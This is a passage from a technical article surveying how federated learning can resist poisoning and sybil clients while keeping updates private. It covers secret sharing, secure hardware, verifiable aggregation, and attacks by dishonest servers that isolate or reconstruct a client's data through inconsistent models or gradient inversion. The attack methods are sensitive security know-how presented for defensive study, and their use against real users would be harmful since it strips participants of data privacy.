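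The new system is already in production. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it with a list of the programs allowed to process it. The secure hardware decrypts the data, computes the gradients and adds noise before releasing a model. Google's staff cannot read the data or the gradients, although an approved program could in principle compare gradients inside the hardware. The protection depends on the hardware, and Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding ways it leaks information.

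This change also restricts attackers. A phone that uploads data can falsify the data but cannot send an arbitrary vector in place of a gradient, so sybils could still be clones or act-alikes, but not clowns.

*Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Apple trained on users' devices to choose which app should handle a spoken request, then tested on about 15 million devices. Each device added noise to its update and encrypted it before sending. The paper does not say whether the server could decrypt individual updates or only their sum. If it could decrypt individual updates, the noise would still make them look less alike.

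Meta also chose secure hardware. According to Daly, Xiao and colleagues, its Papaya system computes gradients on the device and combines them inside a trusted execution environment.

Even if Google's server could read every Gboard update, each phone's history of updates would be very short. One Japanese language model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, or 19.5 million contributions. These came from 8.5 million phones in the older system, an average of 2.3 each, and from 17.8 million uploads in the new one, an average of 1.1 each. One or two updates are too few to even out the differences between batches.

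## Computing similarity on hidden updates

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, which is not enough for FoolsGold. But clients can also jointly compute dot products on hidden data, so a server could learn how similar two updates are without seeing either one.

Two techniques make this possible. Secret sharing splits a value into pieces called shares. A set number of shares is enough to recover the value, and a small enough group of them reveals nothing about it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Most of the systems below use secret sharing because homomorphic encryption is very slow on large models.

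### Multiplying shares

Shamir's secret sharing hides a number as the constant term of a random polynomial. Each client receives the polynomial's value at a different point. For example, one client could hide 3 in $3+2x$ and another could hide 4 in $4+5x$.

| | Hidden value | Share at $x=1$ | Share at $x=2$ | Share at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Second number | 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
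| Sum | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Product | 12 | 45 | 98 | 171 |

Two shares are enough to recover 3 or 4, since two points determine a line. Anyone who holds a share of each number can add or multiply the two shares without contacting anyone else. The shares of the product lie on the curve $12+23x+10x^2$, so recovering the result takes three shares: $3\cdot45-3\cdot98+171=12$. A dot product is a sum of such products, so clients can compute one this way too. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime so that a single share reveals nothing.

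### RFLPA step by step

*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) uses secret sharing to apply FLTrust's rule, which weights clients by their similarity to a reference update that the server trains on clean data. The server first sends every client the length of the reference and a share of it, and four rounds of messages follow.

1. Each client trains, rescales its update to the length of the reference and sends a share of the result to every other client.
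2. Each client multiplies the shares it holds. This gives it a share of every update's dot product with the reference, and of every update's squared length.
3. The clients combine these results and send them to the server. The server recovers the dot products, checks that no update is too long and computes the trust scores.
4. The server announces the scores. Each client uses them to add up its shares of the updates, and the server recovers the weighted average.

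Clients rescale their updates before sharing them, which avoids a slow division on shares. Once every update has the same length as the reference, the cosine similarity is the dot product divided by a number the server already knows. Clients must also convert their values to whole numbers, rounding towards zero so that rounding cannot push an honest update over the length limit. Since phones cannot easily contact each other, the shares travel through the server, encrypted so that it cannot read them and signed so that it cannot alter them.

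The server learns the weighted average and each client's similarity to the reference. The similarity is one number per round, which reveals little about an update with 1.6 million parameters, the size of the MNIST model in the overhead tests. A dishonest server could learn more by manipulating the reference. If it set every value but one to zero, the similarity would reveal the corresponding parameter of each client's rescaled update. The clients would not notice, because they hold only shares of the reference.

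FLTrust's formula sets no limit on the number of malicious clients, but RFLPA must set one because the clients do the computing. In the accuracy tests, 100 clients took part in each round, and any 41 of them could recover an honest client's update by pooling their shares. If 20 clients drop out, the server can correct at most 19 wrong shares.

An attacker with enough sybils could therefore read everyone's updates, as the Mimic attack on FoolsGold requires.

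### Packing several values into one share

With 100 clients and 1.6 million parameters, each client would have to produce 160 million shares if it shared every parameter separately. RFLPA instead hides several values in one polynomial, each at a different point. Packing ten values at a time reduces the number of shares to 16 million.

Multiplying packed shares keeps the positions within the polynomial separate, and this leaks information. Mai and colleagues use the vectors (2, −1, 4, 5, 6, 3) and (1, 2, 0, 3, −2, 1), whose dot product is 6. Suppose each polynomial holds two neighbouring values. If the clients multiply their shares and add up the results for the three polynomials, the server recovers −10 for the first position and 16 for the second, instead of just the total. (The paper's illustration gives 0, 15 and −9, one number per pair, but its formula adds across the pairs.)

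The server learns more from these partial dot products as the packing gets denser. In the extreme case, one polynomial holds the whole update, and the server recovers each parameter multiplied by the matching value in the reference. It can then divide each product by that value to get the update.

To prevent this, the clients add the positions together before the server sees them. Each client splits its share of the result into new shares and sends these to the others. Recovering a value from shares takes only additions and multiplications by known constants, so the clients can recover each position in hidden form from the new shares, without revealing anything. They then add up the hidden positions and send the server shares of the total. In the example, the server would see only the 6. This step also undoes the increase in degree from the multiplication, so the server needs 41 shares instead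 of 81.

### Accuracy and cost

Mai and colleagues tested RFLPA with 10,000 clients, of which 100 took part in each round, and a root dataset of 200 examples. They compared it with BREA, an earlier system by So, Güler and Avestimehr that runs Multi-Krum on secret shares. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| | No attack | 30% of clients send random updates | 30% of clients flip labels |
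|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76 | 13 | 59 |
| BREA | 70 | 68 | 65 |
| RFLPA | 74 | 69 | 69 |

RFLPA prevents most of the damage from an attack but slightly reduces accuracy when there is none. The tests included at most 30 per cent malicious clients, so they do not show what a large group of sybils could do.

The next table shows the resources one round uses for a model with 1.6 million parameters. In the Krum version of RFLPA, the server compares every pair of clients instead of each client with a reference.

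| | Data per client, 300 clients | Data per client, 600 clients | Client's computing time, 400 clients | Server's computing time, 400 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLPA | 82.5 MB | 82.5 MB | 43 min | 26 min |
| RFLPA with Krum | 79.6 MB | 89.9 MB | 76 min | 63 min |
| BREA | 1,910 MB | 3,814 MB | 294 min | 287 min |

Mai and colleagues report that their method uses more than 75 per cent less data than BREA. The saving grows with the number of clients, reaching about 96 per cent with 300, because the method packs more values into each polynomial as clients join. This keeps the number of shares each client produces at about 16 million.

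Computing time is a bigger obstacle. A client needs 43 minutes per round on a 16-core machine, and a phone would presumably take longer. Three systems based on homomorphic encryption were much slower, and their servers needed 5 to 6.5 days per round for 400 clients.

The Krum version is more relevant to FoolsGold. It shows that comparing all pairs need not increase the data much, although it roughly doubles the computing time.

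### Distances between all pairs of clients

In BREA, each client subtracts its shares of two updates, squares the differences and adds them up. The server uses the results to recover the squared distance between every pair of updates, then chooses clients by Multi-Krum. ByzSecAgg, by Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, does the same with smaller shares. Egger and Bitar (2025) state in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that with $n$ clients, of which $b$ are Byzantine and $z$ collude to read others' data, a share in ByzSecAgg can be at most $(n+1)/2-b-z$ times smaller than the update. For 41 clients with $b=10$ and $z=5$, that is a factor of six.

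Distances alone do not tell the server what FoolsGold needs to know. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are as far apart as (11, 10) and (10, 11), but the first pair has a cosine similarity of 0 and the second of 0.995. The server also needs the length of each update, which the clients can compute in the same way. If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the updates of clients $i$ and $j$, then

$$cs_{ij} = \frac{\|\Delta_i\|^2+\|\Delta_j\|^2-D_{ij}^2}{2\,\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

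Even if the server knows every distance and length, it cannot recover the updates, because rotating them all together would leave these numbers unchanged. But it can tell which clients have similar data. If several clients each held images of a single digit, the server could group them by digit, and learning one member's digit would reveal the whole group's. FoolsGold cannot avoid this leak if the server sees the similarities. Mai and colleagues leave the use of differential privacy to limit such leaks to future work, and warn that it may make the similarities less useful.

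Krum and Multi-Krum also cope badly with non-IID data. Egger and Bitar add nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the $n-b$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself. The server picks the neighbours from the distances but must not see any of the averages, and the clients must not find out who the neighbours are. The server therefore fetches the sum for each average with a query that hides which updates it covers, and the clients add the same random vector so that the server cannot read the answer. The server returns shares of the answer, the clients remove the random vector, and the system runs Krum or Multi-Krum on the mixed updates.

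In tests on strongly non-IID MNIST with 40 clients, ten of them malicious, mixing raised Multi-Krum's accuracy from 45.5 to 60.0 per cent under the strongest of four attacks, and from 87.1 to 89.3 per cent under label-flipping. The data each client exchanges grows with the square of the number of clients, whereas in BREA it grows linearly.

To make up for this, Egger and Bitar let clients send much less. Each client measures how its error changes when the model moves a little in a few random directions, and shares only those measurements. For the MNIST model, 64 numbers replaced 7,840. When 15 clients fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, they needed only five numbers per round.

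Such short messages would produce many false matches in FoolsGold. The cosine similarity of two unrelated vectors with $k$ random coordinates has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.45 for five numbers. About 23 per cent of unrelated pairs would exceed the cut-off of 0.38 by chance. With 14 other clients, nearly every honest client would have at least one such match. A long update history would reduce the error, because the directions change every round.

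### Sharing among separate servers

Clients can also send their shares to several independent servers, so that an attacker gains no extra shares by controlling more clients. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses at least three servers and requires more than half of them to be honest, but allows most of the clients to be malicious.

To reduce computation, each client shares only the sign of every parameter change. If the signs of two updates differ in $p$ of $d$ places, their similarity is $(d-2p)/d$. For example, two updates with ten parameters and two differing signs have a similarity of 0.6. For each pair of clients, the servers then check whether the two have a similar pattern of similarities to everyone else, and reveal only a yes or no.

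The servers group the clients by these answers, average each group separately and send each group its own model. They never have to decide which group is honest, so they avoid the problem that honest and malicious clients could exchange roles. The attackers end up training a model for themselves. But honest clients with unusual data may be grouped with few other clients or none.

When 60 of the 100 clients were malicious, the honest clients' MNIST model reached 96.8 per cent accuracy, and a backdoor worked on 0.1 per cent of triggered images. When 90 were malicious, accuracy was 96.3 per cent and the backdoor worked on 0.2 per cent. A subtler backdoor, based on unusual handwritten 7s labelled as 1s, succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time with 90 malicious clients.

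Training ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, took 5.9 GB of communication and 48 seconds per round, compared with 0.76 GB and 24 seconds for ordinary federated learning. The servers also send the yes-or-no answers to the clients, so sybils can see whether their updates still look alike and adjust them.

### Averages of groups

Another way to hide individuals is to average small groups of clients and compare only the averages. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) does this with two servers that follow the protocol and do not collude. Each client sends one server its model plus random noise and the other its model minus the same noise, so the two versions average to the true model.

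DSFL fixes a flaw in LSFL, an earlier system of this kind. In LSFL, the second server sends the first server half of each client's masked value minus the overall average. Suppose the average is 3 and the second server holds the values 10 for client 1 and −4 for client 2. It sends 5 − 3 = 2 and −2 − 3 = −5. If client 1 reveals to the first server that its value was 10, the first server can calculate client 2's value as 2 × (−5 − 2) + 10 = −4. The first server already has the other half of client 2's data, so with one colluding client it can recover every other client's data.

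In DSFL, the servers compare overlapping groups with the overall average instead. A client's score is the sum of its groups' squared distances from that average, and the servers keep the clients whose scores are closest to the median. Clients that are repeatedly left out lose credit until the system removes them.

With ten clients, Herath and colleagues use one group of all ten and six groups of three. They argue that seven group sums are too few to work out ten unknown models. This is true of recovering all ten, but the sums may still reveal one client's model. If three of the small groups do not overlap, the server can subtract their sums from the total to get the tenth client's model.

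Group averages also make sybils hard to recognise. Suppose the sybils all send the same update, every update has length 1, and the honest ones are perpendicular to each other and to the sybils'. If two separate groups of $m$ clients contain $s$ sybils each, the similarity of their averages is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+(m-s)}$$

With one sybil in each group of three, the similarity between two groups is 0.33, low enough for FoolsGold to give both full weight. With two sybils in each group, the similarity is 0.8, and FoolsGold would exclude each group's honest member along with the sybils.

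DSFL's reported accuracy is hard to interpret. On IID data from CIFAR-100, DSFL reached 68.6 per cent with 20 per cent of clients malicious, while plain averaging with no attack reached 55.2 per cent. A defence should not normally beat unattacked training by so much, so the two runs probably differed in other ways.

The reported times and message sizes are also for a small case. With ten clients, a round took 56 milliseconds and required a message of 1,088 KB, compared with 22 milliseconds and 512 KB for plain averaging. At 32-bit precision, 512 KB holds about 131,000 parameters, but even the smaller of the two networks in the accuracy tests has more than a million.

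### Limits on length

A client can prove that its hidden update is no longer than some limit. In RoFL, clients do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden value meets a condition and reveal nothing else about it. In ELSA, two servers check the same limit. According to Mai and colleagues, extending either system to rules such as Krum would be completely impractical.

A length limit stops a lone attacker from multiplying its update by 100, but sybils can stay within it by sending updates of ordinary size and relying on their number. In Fung and colleagues' opening experiment, a limit that accepted the honest updates would probably have accepted the two sybils' updates too.

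Lowering the limit on update length does not reduce the sybils' relative influence. If ten sybils send the same update of length 1, their sum has length 10, while the only honest client with data for the class contributes at most 1. With a limit of 0.1, the sybils contribute 1 and the honest client at most 0.1, so the sybils still have at least ten times the influence. Only the direction of the updates shows that the sybils are working together, and a proof of length does not reveal it.

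### Checking only the combined result

The server can also test the new model on clean data, without examining individual updates, and discard the round if the model has become worse. This needs no additional cryptography. With clean images of 1s, the server would detect that the model no longer recognised them, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in the test data.

A failed test does not show which client was responsible, so the server must discard the honest updates too. That is tolerable if attackers are rare. In the earlier example, where 0.1 per cent of clients were malicious and the server drew 50 per round, it would lose at most 5 per cent of rounds. If there were sybils in every round, training would either stop or continue with whatever poison the test had missed.

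### A median without a server

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses no server. It computes the coordinate-wise median by counting, which is much more efficient on secret shares than sorting.

For each parameter, the system announces a trial value, and every client reports, in secret shares, whether its own value is at or below the trial value. Suppose four honest clients have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and one attacker always answers "above". The system searches from −2 to 2 for the median, which is the point at which the number of "at or below" answers reaches three.

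| Trial value | Count at or below | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 1 to 1.25 |
| 1.125 | 3 | 1 to 1.125 |

The range narrows towards 1.1. Small committees of clients check that every hidden answer is 0 or 1, so each attacker can change a count by only one. The committees pass their totals up a tree, and the top committee adds noise for differential privacy before revealing the count. The protocol assumes that fewer than a quarter of all clients are malicious.

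Adding the noise to the counts instead of to each update preserves much more accuracy. Touat and colleagues simulated 11,850 clients, 24 per cent of them malicious, on a dataset of handwritten characters. Under one attack, with a weak privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon=100$, Giskard reached 63.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 16.0 per cent for the better of two methods in which clients added the noise themselves. Giskard remains weak on strongly non-IID data, where its accuracy under the same attack fell to 18 per cent in a test on MNIST without noise, with 25 of 100 clients malicious.

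The amount of data each client exchanges in Giskard grows slowly with the number of clients but starts very high. Under Touat and colleagues' own communication model, with 10 per cent of clients malicious, the busiest client exchanges 392 GB when there are 1,000 clients and 1.99 TB when there are a million. These figures are for the median of a single parameter, and they rise in proportion to the number of parameters. The busiest client exchanges up to 722 times less data than it would in a design with one committee, but by these figures Giskard is nowhere near usable for a model with millions of parameters.

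### What FoolsGold would need

The table compares the systems by what they reveal, whom they rely on and whether they could support FoolsGold. None of them keeps an update history, so the last column shows what could be added.

| | What the server learns | Who must be honest | Pairwise similarity | Long histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLPA | Each client's similarity to the reference, and the weighted average | About 70 of 100 clients, as configured | In the Krum version | If the same clients keep returning |
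| BREA and ByzSecAgg | The distance between every pair, and the sum of the chosen updates | More than half of the clients | Yes, if clients also share lengths | If the same clients keep returning |
| Egger and Bitar | Distances before and after mixing, and the result | More than two thirds of the clients, with none colluding with the server | Yes, if clients also share lengths | If the same clients keep returning |
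| MUDGUARD | Which pairs are close, and each group's average | More than half of the servers | Yes, but only on signs | After a costly conversion of the signs |
| DSFL | Averages of groups | Two servers that do not collude, and most clients | No | Only a credit score |
| RoFL and ELSA | The sum, and that every update is within the limit | Most clients, and for ELSA two servers that do not collude | No | No |
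| Test of the combined result | The sum | All participants in most rounds | No | No |
| Giskard | There is no server; all clients learn noisy counts and the median | More than three quarters of the clients | No | No |

Update histories are easy to compute on Shamir shares. A client that adds its share of this round's update to its share of last round's has a share of the sum, so it can keep a running total without revealing anything. But the same clients must hold the shares throughout training, which is realistic for a few hospitals but not for Gboard, where a phone contributes once or twice on average. Permanent servers could hold the shares instead, which would also prevent sybils from collecting shares.

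Comparing only the output layer, as FoolsGold does, would greatly reduce the computation. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has 5,130 of the 11 million parameters. For 100 clients, the share-holders would compute 4,950 dot products and 100 lengths on vectors of that size. The pardoning, division and logit steps are slow on shares, so the server could then do them on the revealed similarities.

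The weighted sum would still have to include the full updates, and a sybil could submit a harmless output layer for the comparison and a poisoned one for the sum. To prevent this, the share-holders must use the same shares of the output layer for both, or each client must prove that its two output layers match.

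## An honest server

Fung and colleagues assume an honest server. Such a server must run the aggregation rule as stated, not exploit the updates it reads, and send every client the same model. A server can fail in one of these duties while fulfilling the other two, and each failure needs a different remedy.

| Duty | What a dishonest server can do | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Run the rule as stated | Omit, replace or reweight updates | Proofs of the computation, or servers that check each other |
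| Do not exploit the updates | Reconstruct training data | Hidden updates, noise or secure hardware |
| Send every client the same model | Isolate one client's update inside a secure sum | Clients compare the models they received |

### Omitted, replaced and reweighted updates

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dishonest server can drop some clients' updates, alter them or change their weights. It can also work with malicious clients by favouring their updates. In the five-client example, FoolsGold gives the three honest clients a weight of 1 and both sybils a weight of 0, but a dishonest server could reverse these weights.

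Clients cannot tell from the new model whether the server followed the aggregation rule. Suppose the rule is a plain sum, client A sends (1, 0), and the model moves by (−3, 2). If the server followed the rule, the other clients' updates add up to (−4, 2), but A cannot check this without seeing them. Some set of updates from the other clients would explain any result the server announced. Under FoolsGold, A also does not know what weight its own update received.

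A client could test each new model on its own data, but it would notice a targeted attack only if it held examples of the targeted class or the trigger. A dishonest server could also poison the model without any malicious clients, by training on poisoned data itself and adding the result to the model. Comparing clients' updates would not prevent this.

### Training data from visible updates

A server that reads the gradient of a softmax classifier for a single image can recover the image exactly. For deeper networks, it can search for the image. It starts with random data, computes the gradient $\hat G$ that this data would produce, and adjusts the data to reduce the squared distance $\|G-\hat G\|^2$ to the client's gradient $G$. Some later versions of this method ignore the gradient's length and match only its direction.

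An honest-but-curious server has to work with the updates that normal training produces. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data from updates, reports that attacks by such a server are generally accurate for single images but work less well on large batches and large images. A malicious server can do better by changing the model so that the updates reveal more.

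In one attack from the survey, the server adds a layer in which each unit responds only to images brighter than its own cut-off. Suppose a client's batch has three images with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the cut-offs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first unit's gradient mixes all three images, and the second unit's gradient mixes only the two brighter ones. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the darkest image multiplied by some number. The server finds that number from the gradients of the units' constant terms and divides by it. To choose cut-offs that leave few images between the same two, the server needs a rough idea of how brightness varies across the clients' images. Shi and colleagues say that attacks by malicious servers can work on batches of any size.

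Under FoolsGold, the server has every client's update and the sum of that client's past updates. Unless FoolsGold runs on updates the server cannot read or inside secure hardware, the clients' data is protected only if the operator chooses not to infer it from those updates.

### Different models for different clients

Secure aggregation is meant to make this restraint unnecessary by showing the server only the sum of the updates. However, the server also chooses the model from which clients compute their updates. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that the server can use this control to read one client's update from the sum, even when the secure aggregation is perfect and the server has no accomplices among the clients.

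The server sends the real model to one client, the target, and a prepared model to everyone else. The prepared model makes all the other clients' gradients zero, so the sum equals the target's gradient.

This is easy to arrange in networks that use the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A unit with input $x$, weight $\theta$ and constant $b$ outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x + b) = \max(0,\ \theta x + b)$$

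If the server sets $\theta = 0$ and $b = -1$, the output is 0 for every input. A small change to $\theta$ or $b$ doesn't change the output, so both have a gradient of zero whatever the client's data is. Doing this to the right layers makes every gradient zero except those of the constants in the last layer, which the server can leave out of the network or ignore.

The attack also works with FedAvg, where clients train for several steps and return a complete model. Clients with zero gradients return the prepared model $\tilde w$ unchanged. If there are $n$ clients and the sum of their models is $v$, the target's model is

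$$w_{\text{target}} = v - (n-1)\,\tilde w$$

Summing over more clients does not protect the target any better, and the server needs one round per target. Pasquini and colleagues used an existing inversion method to reconstruct images from the isolated gradients.

The other clients can easily notice this attack, since a gradient that is zero everywhere is very unusual, but the target cannot because the model it receives is genuine.

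A second attack is much harder to spot. It uses as few as two of the model's parameters to test whether the target's current batch contains a particular image. The server trains the target's copy of the model so that these two parameters have a non-zero gradient only when the image is present. In everyone else's copy, it sets the two parameters to zero in a way that keeps their gradients at zero. The sum for these two parameters then comes from the target alone, while the rest of the sum looks normal.

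Pasquini and colleagues tested this on ResNet20, a small image classifier, with three image datasets and 50 target images per setting. The signal always appeared when the target image was in the batch. It also appeared occasionally for similar images, which caused some wrong answers. About 99 per cent of answers were correct for batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96 per cent were correct in the worst setting.

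A malicious server can also defeat secure aggregation by sending every client the same model round after round. Shi and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, in which the updates change so little between rounds that the server can separate them by comparing sums over different sets of participants. According to Pasquini and colleagues, this attack also requires clients to use the same data every round, and it does not suit large services where most clients take part only once.

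### Checking that everyone has the same model

Pasquini and colleagues propose three checks. The simplest has clients leave the round if their gradient is zero everywhere. During the first attack, so many clients would leave that secure aggregation could not finish, and the server would learn nothing. The check does not detect the second attack, because models often have some zero gradients during normal training.

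Clients can also compare short fingerprints of the models they received. They usually have no direct connection to each other, so they must send the fingerprints through the server and sign them to prevent the server from replacing them. This adds a round of messages, though some systems could combine it with the setup for secure aggregation.

The third check builds the comparison into secure aggregation and needs no extra messages. Each pair of clients computes its shared mask from a secret and the model, so the masks cancel only if both clients have the same model. In the earlier example, three clients had the updates 4, 7 and 2, and the numbers they sent added up to 13 modulo 100. Suppose the server gives client 1 a different model, which changes its two masks from 58 and 21 to 34 and 75. Client 1 now sends 13 instead of 83, and the total becomes 43. The server does not know the masks,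 so it cannot work out any of the updates from this total.

Comparing fingerprints and tying masks to the model both rely on a trusted authority to tell clients which keys belong to real participants. Without one, the server could invent clients and answer for them. Both checks also assume synchronous training, because clients in an asynchronous system can legitimately have different models. Pasquini and colleagues leave an efficient solution for asynchronous training as an open problem.

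Differential privacy helps only if the clients add the noise, since a malicious server can skip any noise it is supposed to add itself. Even if the clients add enough noise, anything that can still be learned from the sum is now about one known person.

FoolsGold also depends on the server sending every client the same model, even though its server can already read each update and doesn't need to isolate any. The rule treats similar updates as evidence about clients' goals, which makes sense only if the clients started from the same model. A server could send two honest clients a model in which one parameter has a huge gradient for almost any data. If that parameter changes by 10 in both updates, and the remaining parts of the updates each have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the cosine similarity is $100/101 \approx 0.99$. If FoolsGold includes the parameter in its comparison,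 it gives both clients zero weight. The server would have computed every similarity and weight correctly, so a proof of the aggregation would not reveal the trick.

If the server sent different models to different clients, the clients could detect this by comparing fingerprints of the models they received. This check works even when the server can read individual updates. Tying the clients' masks to the model would not help, because FoolsGold cannot run on masked updates.

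### Proving that the server followed the rule

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, by Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, describes a system in which the server proves that it excluded outliers and averaged the remaining updates correctly. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals no client's update.

The rule is simple because complicated rules take more computation to prove. The clients rescale their updates to length 1, and the server adds up the rescaled updates to get a reference vector $\bar w$. It keeps the clients whose cosine similarity to $\bar w$ reaches a public threshold and averages their updates at the original lengths. Comparing each client with one vector takes fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs.

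The proof relies on commitments, which fix a value without revealing it. To commit to a number $m$, a client picks a random number $o$ and publishes

$$c = m\,G + o\,H$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group. The random number hides $m$, and the client cannot feasibly find another pair of numbers that gives the same $c$. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, so an auditor can compute commitments to the reference vector without knowing any update.

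One round works as follows.

1. Each client rescales its update to length 1 and rounds the values. It publishes a commitment to every parameter and one to the original length, then sends the server the update and the random numbers.
2. The server computes each update's dot product with $\bar w$ and proves that the results match the commitments.
3. It commits to a 1 for every client it keeps and a 0 for every client it excludes, and proves that each choice follows from the threshold.
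4. It multiplies each update by its 1 or 0, computes the average and proves that this is correct too.

Division and square roots are hard to prove, so the third step uses an equivalent test. If $w_i$ is the rescaled update and $t$ is a positive threshold, the client stays in if

$$(\bar w\cdot w_i)^2 \ge t^2\,\|\bar w\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar w\cdot w_i \ge 0$$

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the sign. Without it, an update pointing directly away from the reference would pass.

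The proofs are zero-knowledge, so auditors and other clients do not learn which clients were excluded or how many. Attackers also get less feedback for adjusting their updates to stay just inside the threshold.

Clients post their commitments on a public board where nobody can delete or change entries. An auditor checks the proof against every valid submission that arrived before the deadline, so the server cannot leave one out. Clients sign their submissions, and the system accepts only one per registered client in each round. That does not stop sybils if an attacker can register many times.

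The server must also reveal the average in a form that clients can check against a public commitment, so it cannot give different clients different results. If all clients start with the same model and apply the verified average themselves, they will have the same model in the next round, which also fulfils the third duty.

The second duty still depends on trust, because the server reads every update. The system also assumes that at most half the clients are malicious. Even if this holds, a valid proof does not mean that the rule excluded the right clients. In the five-client example, similarity to the reference is 0.53 for A, 0.46 for B and C, and 0.78 for each sybil. The paper offers the average similarity, here 0.60, as an optional threshold. With that threshold, the server would keep only the sybils and could still prove that it had followed the rule.

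### The cost of verification

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the rule with a fixed threshold under six attacks, with 10 to 40 per cent of clients malicious. They used FEMNIST, Sentiment140 (a set of tweets) and an artificial dataset. FLAegis is an earlier defence from the same line of work, whose steps take too much computation to prove. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, compared with plain averaging without an attack.

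| | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 | Artificial data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rule | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| FLAegis | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Median | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Krum | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

Leaving out the steps that are hard to prove therefore lowered performance by about 0.9 percentage points compared with FLAegis. The advantage over the median is small and comes entirely from FEMNIST. Three other defences lost 10 to 22 points on average because each failed badly under at least one attack.

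Some results were weaker than the averages. On the artificial data, accuracy fell from 92 to about 80 per cent under one attack when 40 per cent of clients were malicious. The tests included no backdoor attacks and no malicious majorities, so they do not show how the rule would handle the threats FoolsGold is designed for.

The next table gives the estimated time per round, in seconds. The last column is for an optional check that clients rescaled their updates properly, which matters if the server might cooperate with a malicious client.

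| Clients | Parameters | Producing the proof | Checking the proof | Checking clients' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 | 9 | 17 |
| 100 | 1 million | 147 | 86 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 | 84 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,803 | 842 | 1,682 |

These figures come from a calculator that estimates the resources cryptographic operations require. Lesaignoux and colleagues also built a prototype and report that it produced and checked proofs within minutes at the sizes they tested. In the largest case in the table, the server needs half an hour per round, or about ten days for 500 rounds. That may be acceptable for the kind of use the researchers have in mind, such as hospitals training a model on scans that took months to collect.

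Storage also grows quickly, because each client publishes a commitment for every parameter. Each commitment takes about 33 bytes, so 100 clients training a 100,000-parameter model publish about 330 MB per round. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the total is about 33 GB per round.

A similar system could in principle prove that the server did FoolsGold's calculations correctly. If clients committed to their updates without rescaling them, anyone could add up a client's commitments from successive rounds to get a commitment to its update history. The server would then have to prove a dot product for every pair of clients, at least on the output layer, followed by the maximum, pardoning, division and logit steps. Clients would also have to keep the same identity throughout training so that their histories could be tracked, which means they could not use the optional signatures that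 are anonymous from one round to the next.

### Several servers

Servers can check each other instead of publishing proofs for everyone. PRoVEFL, proposed by Kasyap and colleagues, uses two or more servers and requires only one to be honest. Clients encrypt their updates under a joint key, and all the servers must cooperate to decrypt them. Each server processes a different part of every update.

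Sorting and comparing encrypted numbers is slow. The servers therefore multiply the values by a random number that none of them knows, decrypt the results together and compare those. Suppose two clients have the values 2 and 5 and the random number is 7. The servers see a difference of −21, so they know which value is larger but not what the values are. Multiplying every update by the same positive number also leaves cosine similarities unchanged, so the approach could support FoolsGold.

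Clients publish a value $g^u$ for each parameter $u$, where $g$ is a public element of a group. The servers use these values to check one another's calculations. If a check fails, an honest server refuses to help with the decryption and the round stops. A single honest server is therefore enough to prevent a false result, although any malicious server can stop training.

The privacy protection looks weaker than Kasyap and colleagues claim. Unlike the commitments of Lesaignoux and colleagues, $g^u$ contains no random number of the client's own. If clients round each parameter to 16 bits, anyone can compute $g^x$ for all 65,536 possible values of $x$ and find the one that matches what a client published. In the version that runs FLTrust, the servers also decrypt the product of each parameter in an update, the random number and the matching value in the reference. A server that has the reference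 can divide it out and recover the direction of the update, which is enough for some reconstruction attacks.

Rules that compare pairs of clients also require a lot of communication in this system. For 200 clients, two servers and a model with 100,000 parameters, Krum required 26 GB and FLTrust 0.5 GB. FoolsGold's total would be closer to Krum's unless it compared only part of the model.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) deals with servers that stop responding. Training continues as long as fewer than a third of the servers are malicious, so a system with four servers can tolerate one malicious server, and one with seven can tolerate two.

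The protocol divides the clients into groups and assigns each group a server as coordinator. Clients mask their updates and split the masks into shares for all the servers. The honest servers help remove the masks only from a sum of updates from enough clients. A public formula reshuffles the groups every round, so a malicious coordinator cannot permanently shut out the same clients. Servers also sign the new model, and clients accept it only if it has enough signatures.

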